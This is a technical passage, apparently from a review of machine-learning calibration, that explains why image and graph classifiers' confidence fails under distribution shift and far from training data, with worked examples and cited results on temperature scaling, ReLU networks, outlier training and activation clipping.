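Under covariate shift, the weighting by Q(x)/P(x) described in the first section recovers the new accuracy, as long as the training distribution covers every input that could occur in use. In the opening example, easy photographs fell from 50% to 10% of the group, so they get a weight of 0.2, while hard ones get 1.8. The estimated accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 60% = 64%, which is correct. But this requires a way to tell easy photographs from hard ones. The model's confidence is 80% both before and after the shift, so a method that used only confidence would detect no change.

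Under label shift, the weights are Q(y)/P(y), and one can work out the new class proportions from the classifier's own answers. Suppose that cats and dogs were equally common in training, and that the classifier is right on 90% of cats and 70% of dogs, for an accuracy of 80%. On the new photographs it answers "dog" 64% of the time. If d is the new share of dogs, then

$$0.7\,d + 0.1\,(1 - d) = 0.64$$

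so d is 0.9, and accuracy has fallen to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%. The calculation depends on dogs still looking like the dogs in training. It also needs the classifier to answer "dog" more often for dogs than for cats, or the equation would have no unique solution.

If neither assumption is safe, one needs labels from the new distribution. Han and colleagues calculate how many their method requires. For a 95% chance of meeting a 90% target in all ten classes of a ten-class problem, it needs at least 57 labelled examples of a class before it can ever leave that class out of an answer. Beyond this minimum, halving the error in the cut-off that decides which classes to include takes about four times as many examples.

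Methods without a general guarantee can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which picks a cut-off so that the share of familiar examples scoring above it equals the model's known accuracy. The share of new examples scoring above the same cut-off is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data. The score can be confidence or, as in the table below, negative entropy, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. When average confidence is used as the estimate, its error is also the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

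| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt test sets | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 17 animal categories, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 animal categories, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 object categories, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but both methods did much worse when the test images showed new subtypes.

### Why a temperature fitted on old data stops working

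In temperature scaling, one chooses the number T that divides the logits z so as to minimise the average loss on n held-out examples:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad p_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

Since the held-out examples normally come from the training distribution, T corrects the model's confidence for that distribution. The model in the opening example was already calibrated and needed no correction, so T would be 1. If there are only two classes, T would have to be about 2.4 to lower the confidence from 80% to the new accuracy of 64%, but nothing in the held-out data indicates this.

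The fitted temperature also depends on the choice of labels. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that fitting to the full range of answers from many human annotators, rather than to a single label per example, gave temperatures about 1.3 times as high for small photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for pairs of sentences whose logical relationship people often disagreed about.

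Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives exactly how the right temperature changes in a simple model. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as the users of a website, partly by averaging the features of their neighbours. In the simplest case there are two equally common classes and a single logit t, whose sign gives the answer and whose size gives the confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−|t|)). The logits of one class follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and those of the other have mean −m and the same variance. For a positive logit, Bayes' rule gives

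$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid t) = \frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

The network is calibrated if κ = 1, overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. Multiplying the logits by κ corrects the confidence exactly.

Suppose m = 2 and s² = 4, so κ = 1. Accuracy and average confidence are both 84%. If noise in the new data doubles the variance to 8, κ halves and the correct temperature rises from 1 to 2. A logit of 2 still gives 88% confidence, but such answers are now right only 73% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 76%, while average confidence rises to about 86% because the noise makes large logits more common.

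The noise changes both the distribution of the measured features and how likely each class is for given measured features, so even a network with the correct probabilities for the training distribution becomes overconfident here. Bahi calls this covariate shift, although the stricter definition requires the class probabilities for given features to stay the same.

Other shifts can raise or lower κ. Suppose that 80% of the links in the training graph join nodes of the same class, and that the signal and noise in the features are equally strong. If that share falls to 70%, κ ≈ 0.59 by Bahi's formula, and the network is overconfident. If it rises to 90%, κ ≈ 1.61 and the network is underconfident.

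Bahi also tested the idea on five real graphs with noise added to the features. A single temperature fitted with labels from the shifted data reduced the ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. Without those labels, the results were unreliable. On a graph of Amazon products, a label-free method that partly relied on ATC estimated accuracy at 81% when it was 38%, and raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.432. On another graph, the temperature fitted on the original data raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206.

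### Early evidence from distorted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting confidence under shift. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements by replacing a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values.

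One of the methods was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. When the training data don't determine the answer, the networks may disagree, and averaging lowers the confidence. For example, if three networks give "dog" 90% and two give "cat" 90%, with no other classes, the ensemble answers "dog" with only 58% confidence. Averaging doesn't help when the networks share a mistake, for example because they all learned the same shortcut.

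The table gives the median ECE over the shifted datasets and, after the slash, the 75th percentile, which reflects the harder shifts.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

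Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. It was still better than no correction on the image datasets, but it made calibration worse on the advertising data.

Ensembles had the lowest calibration error on both image datasets, and most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters did not show the same improvement under medium or strong distortion, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. On the advertising data, the ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than that of the uncorrected model, although its predictions were better by other measures. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for each prediction by the number of networks.

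### New subtypes of familiar categories

Networks seem to lose less confidence than accuracy when they see unfamiliar subtypes, such as a new breed of dog, even in clear and undistorted photographs. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort images into broad categories, then tested them on subtypes that were missing from training. Their largest ImageNet test had 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones held back. The results below are for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, trained from scratch. Figures are percentages or percentage points, with familiar subtypes before the arrow and new ones after it.

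| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| 17 animal categories | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| 26 object categories | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| 25 orders of living things | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On the 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 30.3 points and confidence by only 11.2. Half of the predictions on new subtypes still had confidence above about 93%. Accuracy was below confidence at every confidence level, as we would expect if each level now contained more hard images.

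Su and colleagues tested whether any equally large loss of accuracy would have had the same effect by distorting images of familiar subtypes in 15 ways. They estimated how strong each distortion would have to be to reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes had. On ImageNet, 14 of the 15 could reduce accuracy that much, and at that strength they lowered confidence by an average of 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for new subtypes. (The figure is 10.8 rather than 11.2 because this comparison used a slightly different set of reference images.) The pattern was the same on the other three datasets. Distortion also left the network overconfident, but less so than new subtypes did.

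Confidence also became less useful for picking out errors, with the AUROC falling from 0.931 to 0.783. Su and colleagues argue that no temperature can repair this, because temperature scaling does not change how predictions rank by confidence. That is strictly true only with two classes. With more, changing the temperature can reorder some predictions, but one adjustable number is a very limited tool for separating right answers from wrong ones.

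The usual corrections reduced the average error only a little. A temperature of 1.2, fitted on familiar subtypes, lowered the ECE on new ones from 21.7 to 17.8 points. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, lowered it to 16.6 on ImageNet but did worse than a single temperature on the other three datasets. When Su and colleagues used labels from the new subtypes to fit the temperature, they got a value of about 2 to 3, which reduced the ECE on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperature made the network underconfident on familiar subtypes and raised their ECE to about 10 points, so using it would require knowing in advance which images show new subtypes.

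The network's outputs don't reveal this well. On the three ImageNet-based tests, a confidence cut-off that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12 to 16% of the new ones. Flagging images whose features were far from those of the training categories worked no better than chance. Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels draws the subtypes of each category together in feature space, so that a new subtype ends up among the familiar ones.

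The damage varied enormously between categories:

| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 → 19.3 | 7.6 → 60.0 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 → 5.3 | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7 → 62.0 | 2.2 → 22.1 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 → 91.3 | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 → 96.0 | 1.4 → 2.2 |

The result for big cats may be so extreme partly because "cat" was a separate category. Networks were also less overconfident about categories that had more subtypes in training. To test whether variety itself was responsible, Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed. The difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 30.6 to 22.6 points, and accuracy on new subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8%.

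Pretraining also helped. When Su and colleagues used fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 fine-grained classes, the difference in ECE fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy dropped almost as much as before (28.0 points instead of 30.3), but confidence fell more (14.5 points instead of 11.2). The features also became useful for detecting new subtypes, with an AUROC of 0.747 instead of 0.453, perhaps because fine-grained pretraining had kept subtypes separate.

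With these features, the network's confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on new subtypes, close to the 0.56 points on distorted images. The unusually weak response to new subtypes may therefore be mostly a problem of networks trained from scratch on broad labels, but this evidence comes from one type of network and one dataset.

### Do newer architectures do better?

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that this no longer held in general. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as ImageNet images became more distorted. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary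 images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones.

Minderer and colleagues found that the model families that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet also tended to be best calibrated on rebuilt test sets, drawings and deliberately difficult photographs. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods of correcting confidence, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of model, and a family can keep its rank even if every family gets worse.

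Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences, because the amount of pretraining could not explain them. In one convolutional model, the ECE on ordinary ImageNet after temperature scaling stayed at about 0.018 when the pretraining data increased from 1.3 million to 300 million images. This experiment did not include a model without pretraining or measure calibration under shift.

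The results of Su and colleagues make architecture a less convincing explanation. They trained a vision transformer from scratch, and on two of the three ImageNet-based tests its ECE rose more on new subtypes than any other network's. On the third, its increase was a close second. On the 25 ImageNet categories, its ECE rose by 25.4 points, compared with 19.2 for ResNet-50. The vision transformers that were well calibrated in Minderer and colleagues' study had all had large-scale pretraining, and they were tested on different shifts. Their good calibration may therefore depend on pretraining and the kind of shift as well as the architecture.

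## Whether confidence rises or falls far from the training data

How a network's confidence changes far from its training data depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. A well-known theorem shows that, for one kind, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further away. In well-known experiments with another kind, outputs drifted towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

### Why confidence can grow without limit

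Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the theorem for networks built from ReLU units. As long as no unit switches between a zero and a positive activation, each logit is an affine function of the input, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of linear regions, each with its own affine function:

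$$f(x) = V_r\,x + a_r$$

Here V_r has one row of weights per class, and a_r has one constant per class. The same is true of networks with convolutions, skip connections or max pooling.

In the toy classifier from the first section, for example, the ordinary photograph of a dog had the inputs (1, 0.5, 0). Suppose we multiply all three by a factor α. For any α above 0.5, the first and third hidden units are on and the second is off, so the logits are 1 for cat, 3 − 3α for chicken and 5α − 2 for dog. The network's confidence in "dog" is 84% at α = 1, the original photograph, and rises to 99.9% at α = 2.

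The theorem generalises this example. If no V_r has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Linear regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, every logit is a linear function of α, and the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without bound, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. Two classes could share the largest slope if their rows were identical, which the theorem rules out. They could also share it along some directions, but a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them.

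Suppose there are two classes, and that at distance t along some ray the gap between their logits is 0.5t − 1. The confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5t - 1)}}$$

which is 73% at t = 4 and 99.99% at t = 20. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the second figure to 98.9%, but at t = 38 the network is back at 99.99%. Any fixed temperature only makes the line less steep. Adding a "none of these" class offers no guarantee either, because its logit is also a straight line and may not be the steepest.

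The theorem assumes nothing about training, so it holds even for a network with random weights. It also does not give the distance at which confidence becomes extreme. To estimate this for trained networks, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

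Not every classifier does this. A radial basis function (RBF) network calculates its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples x_l:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each training example adds or subtracts a bump that fades with distance. Far from all of them every logit is close to zero, so all K classes get a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

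$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, all the probabilities are between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.16.

### Images and networks outside the theorem

Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be brightened without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, but they found that valid images can produce the same extreme confidence. They magnified noise and cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. A factor of 8, for example, then makes about seven in eight pixels fully bright. Their four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

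Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for one input and divides the result by their standard deviation. The next layer therefore receives numbers of limited size, however large the input is. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits the logits too, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalisation, an older technique, keeps activations in range for the training data, but not necessarily for a much larger test input.

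Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the output bounded in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, while many networks without one can give enormous outputs for some inputs. They found the same pattern in experiments on networks of ordinary size. A network with bounded outputs can still be overconfident, because even a logit gap capped at 9 allows 99.99% confidence.

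Smooth activation functions also depart from the theorem, though they change less than one might expect. Many transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function. The result is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, so a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3. Some units had positive input weights and others negative ones, so the network's output grew on both sides. It was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000. A similar network with sigmoid units, which flatten out in both directions, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

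These networks predicted a single number and had no normalisation layers, so the experiment doesn't measure classifiers' confidence. It does suggest that layer normalisation, rather than GELU, limits a transformer's logits.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to approach what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

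$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess is the share of each class in the training data. If the animal classifier's training photographs were 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% chickens, the best constant guess would assign those probabilities to every picture. With squared error, the best constant guess is the average training label. For networks that predict both a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of the training labels.

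The experiments covered eight datasets and all three of these losses. The shifts included distorted photographs, sketches, new subtypes of known categories, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs were to the best constant guess. The predicted variances grew under shift, so the outputs were not simply shrinking to zero.

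The evidence from the reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. A model is likely to be less confident about reviews it misclassifies, even without a shift.

The finding also concerns only the direction of the change. In Su and colleagues' tests on new subtypes, confidence moved towards the best constant guess, but by much less than accuracy fell. The constant guess can also be highly confident. If 95% of the training photographs showed dogs, a network that reverted completely to the constant guess would label any unfamiliar picture "dog" with 95% confidence.

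### How unfamiliar features shrink

Kang and colleagues explain the drift as a loss of signal across the network's layers. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds biases. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features, and the features of training images mostly lie along those directions. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside them, so the multiplication removes more of the signal. After several layers, little of the signal is left, and the output depends mainly on the biases.

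An output layer might receive two features, φ₁ and φ₂, but use only the first, so that the dog logit minus the cat logit is 3φ₁ + 0.4. A familiar dog with features (2, 0.5) gives a gap of 6.4 and 99.8% confidence. An unfamiliar animal with features (0.5, 2) has a feature vector of the same length, but the gap is only 1.9 and the confidence 87%. If φ₁ were zero, only the bias would remain, and the network would predict "dog" with 60% confidence, which is the best constant prediction if 60% of the training photographs showed dogs.

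Measurements on real networks fit this account. Kang and colleagues rotated digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and found that the signal left after multiplication by the weights became weaker in the later layers, especially when the changes were stronger. A smaller share of the features also lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. When they replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, so that the output depended only on the biases, it was close to the best constant guess. They saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 given sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

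Kang and colleagues also mathematically analyse a simplified case, in which deep ReLU networks with two classes are trained by gradient descent with extremely small steps. The weights of each layer in these networks come to respond to almost only one direction. The final output is small unless the features of an unfamiliar input happen to lie along that direction. The analysis shows how easily the output can shrink, but they only hypothesise that unfamiliar features miss that direction.

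Their analysis assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The simplified networks have no biases except, in one version, at the output. Doubling an input therefore doubles every value computed before any output bias is added, and scaling an input up far enough would still produce an extreme output.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, described a similar effect as filtering. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when an image patch matches the pattern in its weights. Training adjusts these patterns to separate the known classes, so an unrelated image usually matches them only weakly or in unusual combinations. *DAVIS* (2026), a paper about detecting unfamiliar images, also reports that such images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations than familiar ones.

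Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect on confidence in one formula. Suppose that K classes have output weights of length one, spread evenly in all directions. Let ‖z‖ be the length of the feature vector and c the cosine of its angle to the nearest class's weights. The confidence is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)}}$$

In a network trained on three kinds of digit, one image of a digit had a feature length of 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64, for which the formula gives a confidence of more than 99.99%. A picture of clothing had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25, for which the formula gives 61%, and the network's actual confidence was 56%.

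This also explains why the usual illustrations of the problem can mislead. They show a network with two inputs, whose confidence rises towards the edges of the plot. A network with only two inputs has little to filter, and the most obvious way to make a point unusual is to scale it up.

However, short feature vectors do not always indicate unfamiliar inputs. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares four vision transformers with the same architecture and reports feature lengths that violate a basic assumption of detectors that rely on these lengths.

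### Which inputs produce which result

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two accounts to the type of network. In their view, outputs grow without limit in networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation, while softmax and normalisation layers limit the outputs of other networks. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because softmax keeps probabilities below 1 but still lets them approach 1, as they do in the classifiers covered by the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Kang and colleagues also saw features shrink in networks without normalisation.

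The type of input better explains whether confidence rises or falls. In the two-feature example, the unfamiliar animal had features (0.5, 2) and 87% confidence. Multiplying its features by four gives (2, 8) and raises the confidence to 99.8%, the same as for the familiar dog. Large features can therefore produce high confidence even when they point in the wrong direction, at least in networks without layer normalisation.

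A deliberate search for confident errors can have the same effect without magnification, because it can turn the features towards the directions the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues found that digits altered to fool a network moved its outputs away from the best constant guess and produced larger features than ordinary digits did. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) searched for unrecognisable images with valid pixel values that networks would assign to a chosen ImageNet class. Median confidence reached 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for a vision transformer.

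Such images can be rare among random ones even when they are easy to find by searching. Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had features resembling digits.

Confidence on random noise depends on the network and how it was trained. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 46% on blurred noise, while their CIFAR-10 network had 83%, higher than on any of the four sets of unrelated photographs they tried. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared temperature scaling with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The network with temperature scaling was less confident than the mixup network on photographs of unknown classes, but noticeably more overconfident on random noise.

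Natural images can produce unreliable predictions when they share features with the training data. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 49% on greyscale photographs, 65% on images of clothing and 82% on handwritten letters, which are made of similar strokes. Kang and colleagues found a less obvious case in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the average, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised them. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

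Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem comes from overlap, where an unfamiliar image has nearly the same features as training images. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A measure based on the softmax probabilities separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a statistical model of where the training features lay reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to unfamiliar images whose features were unlike any in training but still produced high confidence, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to overlap.

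Which cause mattered more depended on the dataset. For the network trained on clothing, overlap accounted for 1.5 points and the first cause for 9.7. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, overlap accounted for 17.5 points and the first cause for 2.0. The estimate for overlap may be too high, because it includes any errors in the statistical model.

Overlap almost disappeared in the pretrained networks that Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned, but they tested those networks on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans. These subjects may be easier to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

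### Training networks to be unsure

If the ordinary loss ignores unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to add some to the training data. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for being confident about them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_k \ln p_k(z)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second is smallest when the network assigns all classes equal probability for the noise image z. A stronger version first searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, then applies the penalty there. The table shows average confidence, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

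| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst case near noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Worst case near noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

Both methods removed the overconfidence on noise without increasing the error rate on CIFAR-10, but only the stronger one worked against a search for noise that would produce high confidence. Neither made the network less confident about unfamiliar images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs or pictures of classrooms. Consistent with the theorem, magnifying noise enough still made the more robust network 99.9% confident, though the median magnification needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 times.

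Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the classifier itself so that its confidence must fall. They combined a network's probabilities s_k(x) with two estimates of how common an input is, p_in(x) for the training data and p_out(x) for a broad collection of other images. With M classes and equal weight on the two estimates, the new probability of class k is

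$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\,s_k(x) + p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/M}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and the network is 100% confident in one of them. If p_out is nine times p_in, the combined confidence is 19%, and if p_out is 99 times p_in, it is 10.9%. Both p_in and p_out are sums of Gaussian bumps, and Meinke and Hein require the bumps of p_out to be wider than those of p_in. Far from the training data, p_out is therefore always much larger than p_in, and every class's probability approaches 1/M, which is 10% in this example.

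They also calculated regions around noise images in which the combined classifier's confidence could not exceed 11% on ten-class tasks, then searched those regions for points that would fool other methods. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images, separated plain noise from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.8%. Its AUROC fell to 0% on the worst points near the noise, while the combined classifier scored 100%. The guarantee brought no advantage on CIFAR-100 photographs, where the combined classifier scored 94.2% and outlier exposure scored 95.3%.

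Rashid and colleagues got a guarantee more simply, by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the features, with positive weights, so as the features grow it eventually overtakes the other logits, which grow only in proportion to the features. If the largest ordinary logit were 5s for features of length s and the extra one were 0.1s², the extra class would have the largest logit beyond s = 50.

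One test multiplied the pixel values of random images by 10,000 and set each detector's cut-off to accept 95% of familiar images. Networks with ordinary training accepted at least 99.4% of the random images as familiar on all five datasets, while the new method accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 network with the squared class accepted 6.0%, compared with 51.1% after ordinary training. But a network with an extra class without the squares did about as well, accepting 5.7%, so the benefit on these images seems to come from training on unfamiliar images rather than from the guarantee.

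Adding a class for fooling images does not stop a long enough search either. When Gupta and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with its fooling images as an additional class, it resisted one older search method, but a longer search with their own method still reached a median confidence of 99.7%.

Kang and colleagues suggest making use of the drift towards the constant guess. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining has the highest predicted reward under the best constant guess. As images became less familiar, this network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The approach depends on the drift, so it doesn't protect against inputs that produce unusually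 strong activations.

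## Activation misfiring in image classifiers

"Misfiring" loosely describes three problems. On an unfamiliar image, a hidden unit may activate too strongly, too weakly, or for the wrong reason, as the toy classifier's yellow-sensitive unit does. Researchers have found evidence of all three in image classifiers. Showing that unusual activations cause the errors is harder, because a network's answer can't change unless its activations do.

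### Units that fire too strongly

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, studied the final features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged each unit's activation over ImageNet photographs, then over iNaturalist photographs of species that were not ImageNet classes. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet but varied widely on iNaturalist, where a few units had much higher averages than the rest. Sun and colleagues suspected that these units were inflating the logits and making the network overconfident.

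Their remedy, ReAct (short for "rectified activations"), puts a ceiling c on every unit in the last hidden layer:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

The output layer then calculates the logits from the clipped activations as usual, so the network needs no further training. The ceiling c is set to a high percentile of the activations on familiar images. Sun and colleagues compared seven percentiles, using random noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar images, and chose the 90th, which made c equal to 1.00. One in ten activations on familiar images also exceeds this ceiling, so an activation can count as too strong without exceeding everything the unit produced in training.

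A detector then needs a single number that indicates how familiar the image is. Sun and colleagues mainly used the energy score, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax function:

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This is close to the largest logit when one class dominates. The detector accepts an image as familiar if its score is above a cut-off.

Suppose the raincoat in the toy example is so vivid that the yellow input is 3 instead of 1. The features are then (2, 8, 1), the logits are 1 for cat, 16 for chicken and −5 for dog, and the energy score is 16.0. Clipping the features at 2 changes them to (2, 2, 1) and lowers the score to 4.1. The plain dog photograph, with features (2, 0, 1), keeps its score of 3.2. The raincoat picture's score is now much closer to normal, but the network still classifies the picture as "chicken" with 91% confidence.

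To test the detector, Sun and colleagues set its cut-off so that it accepted 95% of ImageNet images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. This share is the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, and lower is better. The table gives the average over four collections of unfamiliar images, one of species, one of textures and two of scenes.

| Ceiling | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
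|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th percentile (c = 2.25) | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95th percentile (c = 1.50) | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th percentile (c = 1.00) | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th percentile (c = 0.72) | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th percentile (c = 0.50) | 74.62% | 67.14% |

A ceiling that is too low removes useful information along with the excess. The classifier can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the clipped activations to detect out-of-distribution images and the original activations to classify the rest.

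The benefit of clipping activations depended on the images and the score. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered FPR95 from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on textures. When Sun and colleagues used ordinary softmax confidence instead of the energy score, clipping lowered the average FPR95 only from 66.95% to 58.28%. This is probably because clipping lowers many logits together, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. High activations therefore seem to explain less of the network's overconfidence than the headline result suggests.

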